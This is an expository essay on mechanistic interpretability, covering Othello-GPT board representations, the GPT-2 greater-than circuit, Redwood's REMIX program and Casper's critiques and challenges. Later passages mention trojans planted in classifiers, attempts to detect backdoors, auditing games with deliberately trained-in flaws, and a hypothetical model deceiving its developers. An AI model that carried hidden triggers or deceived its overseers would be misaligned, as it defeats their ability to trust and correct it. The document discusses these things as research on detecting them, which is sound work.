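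In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Julian Baldwin made a more drastic edit, inverting the probe to turn a board from a different game into a full set of activations and overwriting the whole residual stream at the latest move with them. When Baldwin did this after layer 4, the model still clearly separated legal from illegal moves on the substituted board. This is strong evidence that the later layers rely mainly on the board, since the edit could have destroyed anything else in the stream. Smaller edits sometimes had unintended effects. In one case, flipping A1 also flipped B2 because the probe's directions for the two squares overlapped.

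### One board or many local rules

These experiments show that the model stores a board and uses it, but not how it computes the board or whether it always needs to. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. They suspect that simpler circuits are enough once few squares are empty. Editing the board still worked in this part of the game, with 0.112 errors against 1.988, so the model seems to use both the board and the simpler circuits.

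The main case for local rules comes from Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. One neuron they studied fires when the latest move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the stored states of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule, which applies only at that spot on the board, is usually right because the opponent has probably just captured that line. When it is wrong, later layers have to correct it. There are also 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal, and individual neurons in layers 4 to 6, each serving a single move, detect 75% of them almost perfectly. Lin and colleagues' best guess is that the whole algorithm is a collection of such rules, though they couldn't rule out a more compact algorithm alongside them.

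*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) automated this analysis by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron. The trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well ($R^2 > 0.7$). Ablating the neurons for one pattern lowered the logit of the move that pattern makes legal by 1.61 on average, compared with 0.72 in positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. Local rules therefore explain much of the model, but more than half of the neurons in layer 5 don't fit them well.

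A board that the model assembles from hundreds of local rules can still be accurate, and later layers can still depend on it, so this finding doesn't refute the claim that the model stores a board. The architecture may even favour local rules. In the discussion under Lin and colleagues' post, one reader pointed out that a transformer can't take the finished board from the previous move and update it, because the current board has to be finished by the same layer as the previous one. Another reply suggested that a bag of heuristics may be close to the best this architecture can do.

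Local rules might matter more for reliability. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability that the model gives to illegal moves, whereas Li and colleagues had checked only its top prediction. This probability rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. A short program that implemented the rules of Othello would never make an illegal move. Nobody has shown that failures of local rules cause the model's errors, but Lin and colleagues had suggested investigating this possibility.

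In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) proposed stricter tests of a world model. They test whether a model allows the same continuations after any two sequences that lead to the same state, and whether it distinguishes sequences that lead to different states. According to Cao and colleagues' summary of the results, a model trained on championship games accepted a move after one sequence and rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a few of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The model trained on random games did not show these failures. Li and colleagues had trained a model on about 112,000 human championship games, and 5.17% of its top predictions were illegal. Random play covers far more of the possible positions than expert play, which probably explains much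 of the difference.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested which structure a model picks up most readily by taking one trained to predict moves in a million games and fine-tuning it to output the true board. Its boards were often wrong but allowed the same next moves as the right ones, so the model had recovered only "enough of" the board for its original task. This doesn't strictly contradict a probe accuracy of 99.6%, because the two tests measure different things in different models, but it is a good reason not to assume that next-move training always produces a complete representation of the board.

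### From Othello to language models

The result confirmed a prediction of the linear representation hypothesis in a case that had looked like a counterexample. Nanda and colleagues themselves raise the worry that supporters can rescue the hypothesis by describing the feature differently whenever a linear probe fails. For example, a neuron that stored the square of a distance could count as a non-linear representation of distance or as a linear representation of the squared distance in Newton's law of gravitation. In Othello, though, there are independent reasons to prefer describing the pieces as "mine" and "theirs". The rules are the same for both players, so a model that stores the board this way can use one set of computations for both. The new directions also made it possible to control the model with much simpler edits.

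Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that the directions are not independent of each other. A standard probe has 192 of them, for 64 squares in three states. Lee and colleagues instead learned one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each state, and computed the score for a square and state as

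$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B f_c$$

where the matrix $B$ is a linear function of the activations. This probe also reached 99% accuracy, with 57.5% of the parameters, and they could recover the ordinary linear probes from it. The score is still linear in the activations once training has fixed the vectors, so the finding refines the hypothesis rather than contradicting it. A list of separate directions leaves out the structure that connects them.

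It is less clear whether any of this carries over to language models, and Nanda called such extrapolation speculative. Othello is far simpler than the world that text describes, and the model is probably larger than the task requires. The board takes up 128 of the model's 512 dimensions, at two per square. Othello-GPT has room for this because it has nothing else to predict, but a language model has many other uses for the space, and simple heuristics may work well enough for it.

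Supporters reply that the experiment was about what next-token training can produce at all. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an analogy in which someone calls out legal Othello moves, and you then discover seeds laid out in a grid that matches the current board. You would naturally conclude that the caller is using the seeds to keep track of the game. The editing experiments strengthen this conclusion, because they are like moving a seed and hearing the calls change. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the Othello tests to seven language models and reported considerably stronger evidence that they learn the board. However, this evidence only covers other architectures playing Othello and doesn't show what they learn from ordinary text.

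Garg's comparison of probes with simple baselines gives more direct but mixed evidence about text. Linear probes on Llama-2 predict the coordinates of places around the world with an $R^2$ of about 0.9, while a baseline that uses only the spelling of the names reaches 0.61. For places in New York City, the probes do no better than spelling. Truth probes trained on number comparisons were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, while a baseline that used only the wording was at chance. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and economic status scored between 94% and 98%, but a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation did about as well. The conversations were role-play written to reveal those attributes, so the probe scores can't show whether the model represents them internally.

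## REMIX's circuits and Stephen Casper's critique

Nanda got his main Othello results alone. A few months earlier, Redwood Research had tried to find out whether a large group could produce explanations like his in parallel. Its month-long program, REMIX (the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment), brought 30 to 50 junior researchers to Berkeley in the winter of 2022–23.

Redwood Research thought the main obstacle to such an effort had been the lack of a clear standard of evidence, which made it likely that many results would be unreliable. It hoped causal scrubbing would fix this and make reviewing everyone's work much faster. Participants also had a software library that made patching experiments quick to write. After a week of training, they studied behaviours of small models, with Redwood's staff directing the work by default, and criticised each other's findings.

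Before the program began, Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's leaders, called this kind of work "streetlight interpretability", after the person who looks for lost keys under the streetlight because that is where the light is. Redwood had picked behaviours like IOI because they seemed easy to explain. When its researchers tried to explain how a model chooses between "is" and "was", they found a huge number of small effects, and Shlegeris guessed that this was more typical of language models. He still found new examples useful, but thought they might stop being useful after ten or so more projects.

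### The greater-than circuit

The program's main published circuit appears in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with two digits above 32. If $s$ is the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ the probability of the continuation $y$, the patching metric is

$$\sum_{y>s} p_y - \sum_{y\le s} p_y$$

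which runs from −1 to 1. The model averaged 0.817 on 10,000 such sentences. Always answering "99" would also score well, so Hanna and colleagues checked separately that the probabilities rise sharply just after the start year.

They then used path patching, with 1701 as the start year in the corrupted prompts, and traced the circuit back from the logits. Seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 attend to the start year and copy it to the last token. Converted directly into logits, their outputs mostly favour the start year itself, which would be a wrong answer. The last four MLP layers, 8 to 11, do the comparison. Layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of all later years, and layer 11 raises those of roughly the next 50 years. Layer 8 affects the output mainly through the other three.

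When only this circuit received the real start year and everything else received 1701, the score was 0.727, about 89% of the full model's. Swapping these inputs lowered the score to −0.366, meaning the model gave more probability to years that were too early than to valid ones.

How the MLP layers compare the numbers is less clear. No single neuron can do it, because each neuron always raises or lowers the scores of the same set of years, and the input changes only by how much. Adding up the effects of the ten most important of layer 10's 3,072 neurons gives a rough version of greater-than. Hanna and colleagues also found that the layers' inputs arrange the start years in order along a curve, which could be a basis for comparing them, but removing the dimensions that contain this curve hardly changed the model's performance. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) later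 reanalyzed this circuit using transcoders.

The circuit also worked on some other prompts, though not always when it should have:

| Prompt (with 1732 as the example) | Model's answer | Role of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| A war "started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" | Later years, correct | Keeps 98.8% of performance |
| A price ranges from 1732 to 17… dollars | Higher prices, correct | Keeps 88.9% |
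| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17" | Later years, correct | Keeps 67.8%, or 90.3% with one more MLP layer and two more heads |
| A war "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" | Later years, wrong | The same circuit is active |
| "1732 is smaller than 17" | Repeats 32, wrong | The model uses other components |

The fourth row is the most interesting because the circuit explains a mistake. Anyone could have found the mistake by trying the prompt, but the circuit shows that the model makes it by applying greater-than in the wrong place. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability. The MLP layers could still be a lookup table that lists the later years for each start year.

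The other product that can be traced to REMIX is ACDC. Conmy and colleagues credit a REMIX participant, Oliver Hayman, with work on an early prototype. ACDC may have been the more influential of the two, since it automated part of the work that many REMIX participants did by hand.

### Was REMIX a good idea?

At the end of March 2023, critics of Redwood published a long assessment of the organisation, which had received about $21 million in funding since 2021. They were impressed by the IOI paper, but thought it was no better than the best work by independent researchers and PhD students with far less money. They had heard that many REMIX projects failed predictably because participants got too little mentoring. Redwood planned to drop this line of research within about six months, and the critics asked whether the program could have been justified even on optimistic assumptions.

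Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, replied that the critics' way of judging research would make any ambitious program look bad, especially early on. He said that if his own most successful projects had failed, people could have called the failure obvious in advance. He thought Redwood had chosen good problems but had been too slow to abandon approaches that weren't working. The critics agreed that the choice of problems wasn't at fault and revised their text. But Steinhardt was mainly defending an earlier project on adversarial training, so his reply doesn't answer the complaint about mentoring.

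Redwood's leaders later criticized the research itself more harshly than the critics had. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt describe losing confidence in late 2022. When they applied causal scrubbing to published explanations, the scores were much worse than they expected. Shlegeris remembers walking around the empty classroom during a week-long break in the program, wondering whether mechanistic interpretability was worth the effort. He now thinks Redwood should "not do interpretability, basically", and should have spent the time thinking about how AI development would go and what safety plan it called for.

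Greenblatt argued that when an experimenter patches a component and the output changes as expected, the experiment shows only that Y is *part* of how the model computes X. Many other mechanisms, each with a small effect, may matter more in total. Greenblatt had spent much of his time on "is" and "was" and found so many overlapping heuristics that he saw no way to reproduce the model's statistics short of training another model. He worked with models of two to four layers, so the result may not fully apply to larger ones, but it is a serious objection to generalising from IOI and greater-than.

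### Casper's three tests

*The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), which Casper began on 9 February, criticised the field from the outside and reached some of the same conclusions. He started from the view that researchers should judge interpretability tools by whether they help someone do something useful. For example, if a researcher hypothesises that a neuron in an image classifier responds to dogs, finding that it fires on some pictures of dogs is only weak support. If removing the neuron stops the network from recognising dogs but changes nothing else, the interpretation has given the researcher some control over the network.

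He proposed three kinds of test, which Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, lists again that June:

- Predict how the model will handle new and interesting inputs.
- Control the model by using the interpretation to guide changes to its parameters.
- Replace the model with a simpler program that does the same nontrivial task.

Casper and his co-authors had built a benchmark of the first kind, which he discussed in an interview with Filan (2023). They planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden trigger, such as a small patch in the picture, that makes the network give an answer the attacker chose. People then looked at images produced by nine interpretability tools and tried to pick out the trigger from eight options. The best result was 49% correct, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Casper thought this was useful to engineers even though,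 or perhaps because, the tools did rather badly.

### Four charges

Casper's first charge was cherry-picking. Feature visualisation generates an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible, and the best-known papers showed examples that were unusually easy to interpret. Researchers also picked out small groups of neurons that seemed to work together, from among very many possible groups, without correcting for the number of hypotheses they could have tried. Casper cited an experiment in which people predicted a neuron's responses better from ordinary images that activated it than from feature visualisations. One commenter replied that, as the original work had already explained, generated images can separate what a neuron responds to from things that merely appear in the same photographs. Casper accepted that the two methods work well together, but still wanted tests on real tasks.

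Casper's second objection was that researchers studied toy problems. A person can easily write a program that finds the name that occurs only once, or compares two years. This makes it much easier to guess what the network is doing, and Casper argued that any practical problem with such a simple solution shouldn't need deep learning. The failures that matter in advanced systems will probably have less obvious mechanisms. The same objection applies to Othello-GPT, where Nanda knew the rules and could compute the true board.

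Casper thought the hardest step in mechanistic interpretability was coming up with a hypothesis about the mechanism, which he compared to writing a program from examples or translating one into another language. He said researchers had avoided the problem of scaling this step by choosing toy problems and having experts do it by hand. He argued that the only mechanistic interpretability work the AI safety community should prioritise was work on generating hypotheses automatically. A commenter thought this was too strict because human ideas are so useful, and that it would be enough if the human labour grew very slowly with the size of the network, for example with its logarithm. That seems a better target, and it also fits later work, since ACDC and attribution graphs automated the search for components but left people to interpret them.

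Finally, Casper said that the field had not produced tools that could compete with other ways of finding and fixing problems in AI systems. A circuit that performs a task on its own is also weaker evidence than it seems of how the full network does the task. Other researchers had shown in 2020 that deleting weights from a random network can be enough to make it perform a task. A search that keeps whatever helps performance might therefore compress the network without revealing how the original worked.

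Casper praised Wang and colleagues for their ablation tests, and thought the studies of curve detectors in image models and of modular addition in a small transformer left little doubt about how those networks worked. He also defended exploratory research and toy models, but objected that they made up most of the field's work and that researchers often had no plausible account of how this work would lead to something practical.

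### The two challenges

Casper also challenged his critics to prove him wrong. He trained two small networks on labels from secret programs he had written, and asked people to recover each program by studying the network. These were still toy problems, but the researchers trying to solve them had not chosen them. Casper and Nanda put up prize money for charity. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the first challenge and, with a qualification, the second. They spent roughly 24 working hours on each and a few more days on tests.

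The first network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two classes with 95.6% accuracy. Casper had supplied one picture of a "1" as a hint. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that 48 of the 200 neurons in the last hidden layer detect similarity to that picture, 31 detect similarity to its negative, and 121 do nothing. The network outputs 1 if either group of detectors fires strongly enough, and 0 otherwise. They summarised this as a rule that assigns the label 1 when the score $\sum_i x_i(c_i - \tfrac12)$ is either high or low, and 0 when it is in between, where $x$ is the input picture and $c$ the hint. The rule matched the network's output on 96.2% of pictures.

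Casper's program had used the total difference between the two pictures, pixel by pixel, again with 0 for middling values. These are almost the same rule. If every pixel of $c$ is 0 or 1, and those of $x$ lie between 0 and 1, then

$$\sum_i |x_i - c_i| = \sum_i c_i - 2\sum_i x_i\left(c_i - \tfrac12\right)$$

so one score determines the other.

The interventions also supported the explanation. Setting the detectors to zero failed because one group's resting value is below zero, so the researchers set each neuron to its minimum instead. Disabling the detectors for "1" reduced the network's accuracy to chance on pictures that resembled the hint and barely affected pictures that resembled its negative. Under causal scrubbing, 93–94% of the network's labels stayed the same. Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability and for causal scrubbing. But he regretted giving the hint,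 because it had let one person find the program only by experimenting with the network's inputs and outputs.

The second network was a one-layer transformer that took two numbers from 0 to 112 and output 0 or 1. Casper's program combined several curved boundaries with a repeating pattern. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, 2023) gives a much simpler explanation of the network. Attention does little, since fixing it at its average leaves 92.9% of the outputs unchanged. Each input number contributes a learned amount along two directions in the residual stream, and the MLP outputs 1 if the totals along both directions are above their thresholds. The network kept about 94% of its performance under causal scrubbing.

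Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had memorised the shape of the boundaries in compressed form and filled in the gaps by interpolation. It had never learned Casper's program, so no one could recover it from the weights. They didn't count this as a failure, because they wanted to know what the model does. Casper agreed that the work deserved the prize, but marked the challenge as solved "with an asterisk". He argued that if networks mostly interpolate, researchers shouldn't expect to find neat algorithms like the one for modular addition, and understanding a network may teach them little about the subject it was trained on. Both points seem right. For safety, the model's actual mechanism matters more than the program behind its labels, but this kind of mechanism gets harder to summarise as the task grows.

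*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge 2* then gave a rather different account of the same network. It arranged the answers in a grid with one row for each value of the first number. Every row follows one of six patterns, such as all 1s, or 0s followed by 1s. Groups of neurons push the left part, the right part or the whole of a row towards one answer, and four hand-picked neurons out of 1,024 reproduced the network's answer 98.7% of the time. Attention also mattered more than the first solution suggested. Fixing six of eight heads and leaving the other two free preserved 98.9% of the answers. On this account, the network has a coherent algorithm for the rows and uses interpolation only to decide where the answer changes. The author had not independently tested the explanation, and the two accounts may be partly compatible. But a good causal scrubbing score on a one-layer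 model still left this much room for disagreement, which is worrying.

### The argument about usefulness since then

The charge about labour has weakened most, now that researchers run circuit searches on models with billions of parameters. The charge about competitive tools has held up better. In early 2023, Redwood tried to detect backdoors with sophisticated methods inspired by causal scrubbing and found that simple baselines did better. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the opening sceptic objects that the explanations so far account for little of models' performance. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* goes further, arguing that years of heavy investment have produced no lasting returns and that explanations in terms of general patterns tend to miss the edge cases, where many of the risks are.

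There are counterexamples. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, says that the number of success stories is rising fast even as outsiders remain dismissive. Casper himself later praised a 2023 study by Schut and colleagues, who extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to skilled players. This is close to the kind of knowledge transfer he had come to doubt because of his second challenge. Anthropic researchers have also used model internals in auditing games, where one team looks for a flaw that another has deliberately trained into a model. But Shlegeris and Greenblatt say that noticing a few active individual features was enough in those cases, and that much weaker tools would plausibly have worked as well.

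By 2025 much of the field had moved towards Casper's standard. He and Nanda both co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a long review that ties the field's purpose to concrete scientific and engineering goals. At the end of that year, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering as its main aim. The team now picks problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, and uses methods from outside mechanistic interpretability where they work better. It measures progress on proxy tasks, which Nanda describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as tasks that researchers can test on today's models. The team also called on other researchers to make the same change.

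A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that large parts of AI safety no longer even aim to solve misalignment, and saw the new approach as another step in that direction. The best argument for continuing to reverse-engineer models is still the one Redwood made for REMIX. Two models could behave identically throughout training, one because it is trustworthy and the other because it is deceiving its developers, and only their internals would distinguish them. Pragmatic researchers can study internals too, and a probe or a single feature may be enough to catch the deceptive model. The two sides disagree about how anyone would know it was enough, since experimenters can only use a proxy task to test a tool on deception they already know is there.
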